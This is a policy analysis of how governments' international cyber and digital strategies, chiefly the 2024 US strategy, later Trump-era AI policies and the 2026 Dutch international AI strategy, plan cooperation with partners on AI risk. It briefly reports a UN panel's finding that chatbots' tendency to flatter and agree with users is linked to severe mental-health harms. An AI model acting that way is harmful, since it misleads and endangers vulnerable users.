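# How governments' international cyber and digital strategies plan cooperation with partners on AI risk

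## What these strategies are and which AI risks and forums they deal with

An international cyber or digital strategy is a government's published plan for diplomacy on cyberspace, digital technology and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). It covers what the government wants from other countries, which of them it hopes to work with and in which international bodies. Foreign ministries usually draft these strategies, and other ministries review them. The US State Department drew up its *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*, of May 2024, with other federal agencies, and it sets priorities for three to five years. *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* (the Dutch International AI Strategy), of July 2026, is the joint work of several Dutch ministries and deals only with AI.

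Such a document usually has no legal force. Courts cannot enforce it, foreign partners cannot claim anything under it, and the next government can drop it without repealing anything. It still matters politically, because diplomats quote it in negotiations and members of parliament can ask a minister what became of it. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a law that puts duties on companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, and regulators can fine companies that ignore them.

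A national AI plan covers domestic matters such as research funding, skills, data centres and the use of AI in public services. A footnote in the Dutch cabinet's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* places national efforts outside the strategy's scope, even though they serve the same goals. But the strategy also relies on export controls (legal limits on which foreign buyers may receive a technology) and the screening of foreign investment, which are domestic legal powers with effects abroad. The US State Department conceded in 2024 that the success of its diplomacy "depends in part on consistency and action at home". Anyone who wants to know what a country will do about AI risk therefore needs the domestic plan as well.

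Strategies also follow from earlier policies. The 2024 US strategy implements the National Security Strategy of October 2022 and the National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023. The Dutch strategy builds on more than ten earlier laws, treaties and plans. Dates matter because a strategy can stay in circulation after a new government has replaced the policy it was based on.

### From cyber security to AI

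Governments have argued about computer security at the United Nations since 1998, when Russia put a draft resolution before the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and security. According to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, groups of government experts, and later working groups open to every state, produced a series of consensus reports between 2010 and 2025. Together these reports make up the framework of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, which has five parts: existing and potential threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures (such as a directory of contact points), and capacity building (training, money and technical help that let a country manage digital risks itself).

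One of the norms is that states should not damage critical infrastructure that another country's public depends on. According to IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations, the working group's final report of July 2025 describes the norms as voluntary and non-binding, so states that ignore this one break no treaty. Most governments agree that international law applies online but disagree about how. Some want a new binding treaty on cyberspace, but most see no need for one and fear that negotiating it would undo what they have.

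*Resetting cyber relations with the United States*, by Pawlak and Painter, calls the United States one of the main architects of this framework. It says that after Donald Trump's return in 2025, Washington came to see the UN as one venue among many, worth using when it brings the United States a concrete benefit. The change matters to every government that had counted on the United States as a partner in its cyber diplomacy.

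By 2024 these strategies covered more than security. The State Department's strategy includes undersea cables, cloud computing, data centres, satellites, consumer devices and AI. The department argues that a country cannot build a digital economy that benefits everyone without first securing it. It organised the strategy around "digital solidarity", a readiness to work with partners on shared goals, build their capacity and help them when they are attacked. AI was one heading among several in that strategy, but two years later the Dutch cabinet devoted a whole strategy to it, alongside an International Cyber Strategy that runs from 2023 to 2028.

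Some existing cyber policy tools were easy to apply to AI. The Dutch cabinet sees its cyber record, including good information on threats and cooperation with companies, as a basis for detecting AI-related attacks early. Cyber norms fit less well because they restrain states, while private companies build and run most advanced AI systems. A commitment between foreign ministries affects these companies only if a government turns it into domestic rules or the companies choose to comply. The Dutch strategy describes technology firms as a new category of player in the international order. When the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, met at Évian in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with them (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening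 US-China divide*).

### Misuse, faults and dependence

"AI risk" in these strategies covers at least three problems, each of which calls for a different kind of partner. The Dutch cabinet names all three: people who use AI for cyberattacks and disinformation, systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably, and Europe's reliance on foreign suppliers.

The first risk is misuse, where the AI system works as its user intends and the user means harm. At a UN meeting on cyber security in July 2026, France, Japan, Brazil and others described AI as a force multiplier for attackers because it automates the search for software flaws, makes fake messages more convincing and lets people with few resources mount attacks that used to take skill. This account comes from UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary that the UN's disarmament research institute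 drafted with AI tools and then checked. A government facing such an attack needs help from whoever saw the attacker first or can catch them, which may be a neighbour's cyber security centre or the police in the country where the servers are. Shared values help with trust, but during an attack it may be more useful to have a contact to call in an unfriendly government. The UN has a directory of contact points for such calls, although Digital Watch reports that governments' feedback on its use has been highly mixed.

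Faulty or unpredictable AI systems can cause harm without an attacker. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI has documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users. Police cooperation doesn't help in such cases. A government needs a partner that can test the system or that the developer gives access before release, and few states can fill that role. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, and it has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. A small country that wants early warning about a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, would benefit from close ties with the center.

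Depending on a friendly country for AI is also a risk. In mid-2026 the Trump administration put an embargo on Anthropic's latest models. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argued in a commentary on 1 July that this wrecked the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. Shared test reports and police contacts would not help a foreign ministry or hospital that had built its services on such a model. It would need another supplier, a group of fellow customers large enough to bargain, or a product that the supplying country needs. The Netherlands has such a product in its chip industry, above all ASML's chip-making machines. Even so, the Dutch cabinet calls full independence neither feasible nor desirable and aims to cut the riskiest dependencies. Its aim is modest because computing power is so concentrated. By the UN panel's count, the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing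 power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

So the country best placed to help with faulty systems is also the largest source of dependence. A strategy that refers only to "AI risks" and "partners" hides this conflict. The categories also overlap, since an AI agent that breaks into a computer by mistake looks just like a deliberate attack to the victim. Some concerns fit none of the categories. The Dutch cabinet also lists data centres' use of energy and land, the erosion of human autonomy and changes in warfare.

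### The forums

The Dutch cabinet cites about a dozen international forums on AI and complains that, as such forums have multiplied, their efforts have remained fragmented and their effect has not kept pace. Much of the diplomacy on AI risk takes place in six forums, which differ considerably in whom they include and what, if anything, they require.

The Council of Europe is the only one of the six to have produced a treaty, which is not yet in force. It is a human rights organisation, larger than the EU and separate from it. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024 and aims to keep the use of AI consistent with all three principles. Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Other signatories include the United Kingdom and, outside Europe, Canada, Japan,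 Israel, Uruguay and the United States.

Signing binds a government to little until it ratifies. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three of those were still needed. Parties' obligations will also differ once the convention takes effect, because each may choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly. Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will act through its AI Act, and in 2026 it delayed that law's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

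The G7's Hiroshima AI Process tries to influence companies without legislation. Leaders launched it at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and by the end of October they had issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by an American policy group, records that Japan then widened participation through a Friends Group in May 2024 and a Partners' Community in February 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries, does the daily work. Since 7 February 2025 companies have been able to send it reports on how they assess risks, handle incidents and share information, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* provides for publishing these reports.

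Reporting is voluntary, and the companies describe their own practices. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists thirteen firms that initially promised to take part. Seven are Japanese, six are American and none is Chinese. A second version of the framework, which the OECD (2026) designed to bring in smaller businesses, followed on 28 May 2026. It will widen participation, though smaller firms seldom train frontier models. G7 digital ministers welcomed the new version the next day, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from the Évian summit three weeks later did not mention the Hiroshima process. The OECD is still running the process, with a 1 September deadline for companies to submit reports for its next review, but it is hard to tell how much the leaders still care about it.

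The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. They have no fixed membership, charter or permanent staff, and each host chooses the theme and the guests. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the New Delhi summit, in February 2026, was the first in the Global South. At its close, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI, and the number of endorsements later rose to 91. The United States and China both endorsed it, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign in Paris the year before. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration, only a set of voluntary initiatives. The list posted by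 the Embassy of India in Belgrade includes Iran and Myanmar as well as Germany and the Netherlands, and a text that all four can endorse will not settle much about how to use AI responsibly.

The summits' most substantial product may be a book-length scientific review that the governments at Bletchley commissioned. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content, while 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory panel. The Dutch cabinet cites the 2026 edition as a source for its own list of risks.

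The UN has its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It is easily confused with the other body, partly because the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads that one and co-chairs the UN panel. The UN panel has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, the UN (2026) announced, with findings in seven fields ranging from the science of AI to child safety. A full report will follow in 2027. The panel's main concern is that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies so that governments could not accuse them of taking sides. This leaves policy choices to a political body, where agreement is much harder.

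That body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created together with the panel in 2025. All 193 UN members may attend. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE. The dialogue makes no binding decisions. Tanner and colleagues report that in the written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part in the dialogue at working level.

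The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea will chair a second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task, which is bigger than their predecessors', is to get governments to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities for AI governance in time for a UN review of its Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Joris de Mooij, who describes this task in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), notes that governments still differ even on the scope of the subject. The General Assembly has so far not provided for a third session.

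The UN discusses cyber security on a separate track, in a new forum called the Global Mechanism. This is the permanent successor to the earlier working groups, and every member state belongs to it. According to Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation, it works in five-year cycles, with one plenary week and one week of thematic talks each year and a review conference at the end of the cycle. It continues discussion of the voluntary framework and cannot make binding decisions. Egriselda López of El Salvador chaired the first plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, two weeks after co-chairing the AI dialogue in Geneva. Australia and Egypt lead a thematic group on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead one on basic capacities. Both groups were scheduled to first meet between 7 and 11 December 2026.

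Familiar disputes over procedure and participation are slowing the UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security. At the opening session in March, Russia insisted that every decision rest on consensus, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. States have since objected to the accreditation of outside experts, including Britain's Royal Institute of International Affairs. In July, delegates discussed AI mainly as a tool for attackers. They also asked the mechanism not to duplicate the talks on AI governance elsewhere in the UN, UNIDIR reports. With the two tracks kept separate, neither would clearly cover a faulty AI system that damages another country's power grid.

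The last forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a small technical group that connects state bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Ten members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its founding statement refers to "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had both dropped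 "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

The network's new name describes its work more accurately, because members agree on how to test models and leave each government to decide what to do about the results. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out what a model can really do. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents the document as help for outside evaluators. The document does not oblige members to share results. At the same time, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, which are often the findings a partner would most like to see.

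Governments thus discuss misuse and faults in several of these six forums, but they barely discuss dependence outside the UN dialogue, where developing countries press for computing power and skills of their own. Governments that worry about supply tend to turn to bilateral deals or to supply-chain groups such as the American-led Pax Silica, which the EU and the Netherlands joined in June 2026.

### Five questions and a scale for promises

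These strategies are long and friendly in tone, and two that sound alike can commit their governments to very different things. Five questions help to tell them apart.

1. Which risks does the government name? Misuse appears almost everywhere because nobody objects to fighting it. Naming dependence can mean criticising an ally.
2. Who are the partners? The usual phrase is "like-minded partners", states that a government treats as sharing its values or interests, and strategies seldom list them. In 2024 the State Department offered to work with any country committed to open, safe and secure technology, which leaves the judgement to Washington.
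3. Through which channel will they cooperate? A treaty, a summit, a network of testers and a bilateral agreement differ in speed as well as in force.
4. How strong is the commitment?
5. What review does the government promise, and to whom does it answer for the result?

Answering the fourth question requires a way to measure how firmly a sentence commits a government. A sentence that only names a risk is the weakest commitment. It becomes firmer as it adds an action, a body responsible for the action, a date and finally a budget. Two sentences from *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* are far apart on this scale. In one, the cabinet addresses compute governance, meaning rules or oversight for the computing power used to train and run AI, and in the other it promises parliament a progress report.

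| What the sentence contains | Weak: compute governance | Strong: progress report |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Misuse and escalation | None; the sentence concerns procedure |
| Action | "Explores" further forms of international governance | Reports in writing on how far it has carried out the strategy |
| Responsible body | "The Netherlands", with unnamed like-minded countries | The cabinet, which answers to parliament |
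| Date | None | Every two years |
| Budget | None | None |

The weak sentence is weak mainly because of its verb. "Verkent", Dutch for "explores", commits the cabinet to no result that anyone could later check, and a single meeting could fulfil it. Comparing verbs across languages also takes care. American officials write that the department "will" do something, while much of the Dutch text is in the present tense and uses "zet zich in voor", roughly "works towards", which sounds energetic but promises only effort.

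The promise to report every two years is firmer because a member of parliament can tell when a report is due and ask for it. But it has no funding and no date for the first report. The promise is made to the Dutch parliament, so a foreign partner gains nothing from it directly. Two years is also a long interval for this subject. The UN panel estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double three to six times between reports.

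## The United States: the 2024 strategy and the policies that followed it

American companies build most of the leading AI models, and American officials decide which countries may buy the best chips, so every other government's plan for AI risk depends partly on Washington. In its May 2024 strategy, the Biden administration planned to manage AI risk with partners through common principles, shared testing methods and aid. Since July 2025, the Trump administration has mostly offered partners American AI to buy and asked them to adopt American export controls. Both administrations, however, wanted allies to prefer American technology and objected to foreign rules that hindered it.

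### Digital solidarity

The term "digital solidarity" comes from a 2022 article by Pablo Chavez on Lawfare, a law and national security website. The State Department made it the theme of the 2024 strategy and set three principles for applying it. American diplomats would promote the benefits of technology within international law, including human rights law. They would treat cyber security, development and innovation as one subject. They would also deal with the whole chain of technology, from undersea cables to household devices.

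The strategy divided the work into four action areas: building open and secure networks, agreeing compatible rules for data and new technologies, holding states to the UN's norms for cyberspace, and strengthening partners' own capacity. AI appears mainly in the second. The most convincing examples of solidarity are in the fourth, where the department described its help for countries under attack. After repeated ransomware attacks disrupted health care, tax collection and customs in Costa Rica, the United States announced $25 million in aid and helped set up a central security operations centre. It sent technical teams to Albania after a destructive attack in 2022, which it blamed on Iran, and later put more than $50 million into protecting Albanian networks. The United States, the UK and the EU had together given Ukraine more than $100 million in cyber aid since Russia's full-scale invasion.

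Partners could check these claims because each included an amount and a recipient. Congress had also provided $500 million for secure chip supply chains and telecoms networks and created a new fund for cyber and digital aid. The department specified no such sums for its AI plans.

### The 2024 plans for AI

Department officials worried that AI would widen inequality, destabilise economies, weaken competition, harm consumers, aggravate discrimination, invade privacy, strengthen cyberattacks and help authoritarian governments to watch and repress people. They had already seen governments and criminals use generative AI to spread disinformation. They also noted that the energy demands of chips and data centres could stop poorer countries from developing their own AI.

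Economic harm takes up much of this list. The misuses listed are cyberattacks, repression and disinformation, and the faults are mainly bias. The State Department was also working with the Department of Homeland Security to help foreign partners prevent and recover from disruptions to critical infrastructure, whether caused by an attacker using AI or by the operator's own AI. That would cover a faulty system that damages another country's power grid, the case that neither of the UN's two tracks now covers. The department saw a risk in countries' reliance on Chinese suppliers, but did not count reliance on American ones as a risk.

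Much of the AI policy extended American arrangements to other countries. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, and eight more followed in September. The administration then used the G7's Hiroshima process to expand these commitments into an international code of conduct, and by 2024 its diplomats were trying to persuade countries and companies outside the G7 to support the code. The US and British AI safety institutes signed a memorandum on measuring and evaluating AI risks, which the State Department called a first step towards a global scientific consensus. The department hoped for similar support for a political declaration on military AI, which covered every military use, whereas UN-backed talks in Geneva dealt only with autonomous weapons.

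Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added more tasks. The State Department and USAID, the American aid agency, were writing a playbook on AI in international development. They were also working with other agencies on a research agenda and a framework for managing risks to human rights. The State Department intended to lead a task force on detecting and labelling synthetic content. USAID and other donors had formed a partnership to promote safe AI in poorer countries, including in Africa.

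These passages fall in the middle of the commitment scale. They usually name an action and an agency, which many strategies don't do. But the department "is engaging" partners on infrastructure and "plans to lead" the task force. None of the AI tasks has its own deadline, so a partner promised help with AI could not have known when it was late.

The State Department took a less friendly tone on digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or bloc to control the technology, data and infrastructure it depends on. It grouped "narratives of digital sovereignty" with protectionism, complained that even "some of our close partners and allies" had taken up the idea, and promised to keep arguing against digital services taxes, network usage fees and laws that force companies to store data locally. It argued that such measures make a country feel more in control but often harm its growth and security.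 Some allies had threatened to bar American cloud companies from their markets, partly because they feared losing control over their data. The department answered that American law already allows agreements with proper legal protections.

The 2024 strategy is weakest on where data should be stored. Officials had good reason to say that storing data domestically does not make it safe. According to the strategy, Ukraine protected essential records by moving them to the cloud while Russian forces were destroying the buildings that held them. But that protection depends on a supplier who is willing to help. The State Department had no answer for an ally who asked what would happen if the United States cut off the service.

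### What became of the strategy

The State Department wrote the strategy to cover three to five years, but in less than two the government had ended or replaced the main policies and programs it relied on. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. USAID stopped operating as a separate agency that July. The White House also replaced the two policies the strategy was based on, the National Security Strategy in late 2025 and the national cyber strategy in March 2026.

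The department also split its work on cyber and digital policy. Its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, founded in 2022, used to report to the deputy secretary of state. In 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio's reorganisation moved the bureau to the economic side of the department and gave security threats from cyberspace and AI to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, on the arms control side. The split has some logic, since negotiating about cloud markets and answering a cyberattack are different jobs. But the 2024 strategy called for treating security and the digital economy together, and a foreign diplomat with a problem that involves both now has to deal with two offices. The department has also published a newer AI strategy, but Seldon's *State Department Releases 2026 AI Plan to Advance American First Foreign Policy* describes it as a three-year plan for the department's own use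 of AI and data, so it doesn't replace the 2024 strategy.

In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations. One was the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which matches countries that need cyber training with donors that can provide it. Pawlak and Painter point out that the United States had been instrumental in setting it up. Another was the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends human rights online. The United States had chaired it in 2023 and used the position to promote safeguards for AI. The list also included a European centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats such as disinformation and sabotage. The administration had already announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, at the end of 2026. The 2024 strategy had named UNESCO as a forum where American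 diplomats discussed AI risk.

The United States remains in the G7, the OECD and the network of institutes that test advanced AI, so Britain and Japan can still talk to American testers. Most of what it gave up dealt with training, human rights and resilience, which matter most to countries with few experts of their own. The Global Forum, through which small countries have learned about cyber defence, has lost one of its founding donors.

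### The AI Action Plan's diplomacy

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, is mostly a domestic plan, but one of its three pillars deals with diplomacy and security. It says the United States leads in chips, data centres and models and should turn that lead into "an enduring global alliance". To do so, the United States would export the whole "stack", from chips and models to finished applications and the technical standards behind them, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The White House warned that these countries would turn to US rivals if the United States failed to meet their demand.

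The White House also wants members of the alliance to follow American export controls and not to "backfill", which means selling China what American firms may not. Allies that backfill can expect secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The plan also calls for small groups of countries to agree on controls, so that the United States need not rely on treaty bodies alone. These controls should cover everything the United States restricts now or in future. Few governments would willingly commit to restrictions that have not yet been written, which may explain the threat of tariffs.

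The White House accused the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other international bodies of producing too many "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and said that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Only a year earlier, American diplomats had been recruiting supporters for the G7's code of conduct. The plan directed the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in these bodies to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence, and did not call for leaving them.

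The plan puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI safety institute, in charge of testing whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. The center must also look for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' AI systems. The plan names developers, research institutions and other American agencies as partners in this work, but does not provide for sharing the results with allies. It also proposes a center for exchanging information on AI threats, which would serve American critical infrastructure.

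Biosecurity shows the same pattern. The White House calls it "essential to work with allies and partners" on screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that criminals can't order from a less careful country. All three actions it then recommends are domestic, including a requirement tied to American laboratories' federal funding. On the scale of commitment, cooperation with partners gets only a sentence stating the risk and the intention.

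### Two security strategies

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (November 2025) turned parts of the plan into general foreign policy. One of the five core interests it lists is that American technology and standards "drive the world forward", particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It offers better trade terms, technology sharing and defence purchases to countries that take more responsibility for security in their own regions and "align their export controls with ours". It mentions AI a handful of times, always as a source of economic or military strength, and does not mention that AI systems might fail or be misused.

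Two other passages should interest any country that buys American AI. The White House insists, quoting Alexander Hamilton's argument, that the United States must never depend on an outside power for core components of its defence or economy. In the chapter on the Western Hemisphere, it wants agreements with the countries "that depend on us most" to be sole-source contracts for American companies. The White House thus wants to avoid depending on other countries while benefiting from their dependence on the United States. Other great powers probably think the same way, though they seldom say so in published documents.

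The cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 continued in this direction. It shifts the emphasis from defence to imposing consequences on hostile states and criminals, and relies more on private companies, including for offensive capabilities, according to *A New, More Offensively-focused, Cyber Strategy* (2026) in Tech Diplomacy Now, a newsletter from an institute at Purdue University. Its six pillars cover adversaries' behaviour, regulation, federal networks, critical infrastructure, technological superiority and talent. None is devoted to partners abroad, who had a whole action area in the 2024 strategy. A stronger American offensive may well protect allies by disrupting gangs that also attack them, but it does less for countries that want to run their own defence.

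### Exporting the American stack

The export programme is the part of the new policy that is furthest along in implementation. Trump ordered it in July 2025 through Executive Order 14320, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), the under secretary for international trade linked American leadership in AI to the country's "ability to export our AI to allies around the world".

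Under the American AI Exports Program, American companies form a consortium and put together a package with every layer a customer needs: computing hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technology, according to a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Officials review each package against national security and foreign policy requirements. Those that pass go on what the Commerce Department calls a "menu", which American commercial diplomats show to foreign governments and companies.

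Consortia could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026, and the International Trade Administration (2026), the Commerce Department agency in charge, reported 78 applications. On 16 November the department chose 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence", although the packages contain ordinary commercial AI. Several companies lead more than one consortium, so IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts only 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake.

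Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that a place on the list brings diplomatic support, quicker export licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, but no contract. A second route opened on 30 November for companies pursuing a particular foreign deal. They need to supply only the layers the customer wants, which will suit a government that already has data centres or prefers its own models.

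The programme may change less than its publicity implies. Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil warned in June that the administration risked approving deals that companies would have made anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), they argue that it should treat the programme as economic statecraft. That is sensible, because if Microsoft sells cloud services to a rich ally that was already its customer, the United States gains little influence and the ally little security. The programme would achieve more where a country was about to choose a Chinese supplier, or could not have afforded an American one without federal finance.

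The State Department also runs Pax Silica, its supply-chain group for AI. In June 2026 it announced an expansion of the group, Combs (2026) reports in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. In August it started a programme to speed up trade with allies in AI-related goods, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The United States also has a series of bilateral technology agreements, many of which are non-binding and still lack formal contracts or enforceable investment commitments, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*.

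### Who may have the chips

Allies that want to train or run advanced AI need American-designed chips, and the Biden administration also restricted some allies' access to them. In its last days, in January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, while most other countries, including NATO members Poland and Portugal, faced caps. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reports that the framework provoked a backlash among allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

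The United States then bargained with individual countries and introduced new restrictions aimed at China. The Action Plan proposed that chips report their location so that officials could tell if a buyer had passed them on. But Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in third countries, as several Chinese labs did.

On 16 November 2026, the day it announced the export consortia, the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Its interim rule, in force since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms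 embargo and requires licences for five more countries. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former head of the chip company Nvidia.

The rule gives the United States influence over which customers data centres in partner countries can serve. An operator in a friendly country may have to turn away Chinese clients or wait for a licence, even if its own government has no objection to them. The rule makes sense as a security measure, because a ban on exporting chips to China achieves little if Chinese labs can rent the same chips in another country. But part of the burden falls on countries that had no say in the rule.

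In the same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement that allows exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Under the Diffusion Framework, governments could look up which tier they were in. Access now depends more on what they can negotiate, which favours countries with money to invest.

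### Talks with China

The State Department's 2024 strategy described China as the broadest and most persistent cyber threat to American networks, but officials from the two governments still met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risk. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Neither the Action Plan's international pillar nor the 2025 National Security Strategy provides for such a dialogue to continue. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) comes closest to leaving room for one. It accepts that "cooperative mutual restraint" sometimes serves American interests, citing the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space. That passage does not mention AI, but elsewhere the White House writes that artificial general intelligence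 could bring fundamentally new threats and promises to keep assessing where restraint in new technologies would be worthwhile. An official proposing talks with Beijing could quote both passages.

Experts can also meet without a government mandate. The Sandia National Laboratories paper *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends that more scientists take part in "Track 2" meetings, which bring together non-officials, and "Track 1.5" meetings, where officials join in a private capacity. If such meetings prove impossible, it suggests Britain and Japan as partners for advancing international governance. Those countries can help with testing and standards, but they can't keep Washington informed about new systems built by Chinese labs.

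### The two periods compared

The table compares the two periods on the five questions from the previous section and on what the United States asks for in return. The right column combines several documents, the most important being the Action Plan.

| Question | Strategy of May 2024 | Policies since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, bias, disrupted infrastructure; reliance on Chinese suppliers | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, backdoors in rivals' AI; reliance on Chinese technology |
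| Who is a partner? | "any country or actor that is committed" to open, safe and secure technology | "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" |
| What does Washington ask in return? | Respect for human rights, trusted suppliers, open markets for data and services | American technology, and controls that "align" with American ones |
| Through which channel? | G7, OECD, UN, Council of Europe, links between testing institutes | Export packages, bilateral deals, Pax Silica, small groups on export controls |
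| How strong is the commitment? | Actions and agencies, with money for cyber aid but none earmarked for AI | Lead departments but few dates or sums; licences and tariffs to enforce controls |
| What review? | Four "signposts" of progress, no promised report | None in the Action Plan's international pillar |

The 2024 strategy and the Action Plan both allow any country that meets their conditions to become a partner. Under the 2024 strategy, a country qualified, at least in principle, by how it developed and used technology. Under the Action Plan, it qualifies by joining an American alliance, and its system of government matters less. The 2025 National Security Strategy says that the United States seeks good relations with countries without imposing democratic change on them. This makes it easier to work with the Gulf monarchies, but it also removes one reason for a government buying American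 AI to promise not to use it to spy on its citizens.

The Biden administration made partners many promises in soft language and few demands that it could enforce. The Trump administration has used its firmest language for what partners must do. To enforce those demands, the Commerce Department can refuse a licence and the president can impose a tariff. Allies have no comparable right to receive test results, warnings or an uninterrupted supply.

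The 2024 strategy offered modest but usable measures for reviewing progress. The State Department expected, among other things, common principles for responsible AI, investment in testing, and more practical UN talks on cyber security. The testing institute still exists under a new name, and the UN now has its permanent mechanism. Allies can therefore still build on parts of the 2024 programme, even though the department has since changed its priorities.

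### One trusted supplier

The best case for the later approach starts from the fact that most countries will buy advanced AI from abroad whatever Washington does, so it matters who sells it. *Washington Working to Expand AI Globally*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a complete American package makes it easier for allies to adopt secure and capable systems. A health ministry with a small technical staff is likely to make fewer mistakes with parts that already work together than with a chip, a cloud service and a model from three different countries. And if allies run the same systems, a flaw that one of them finds can be fixed for all.

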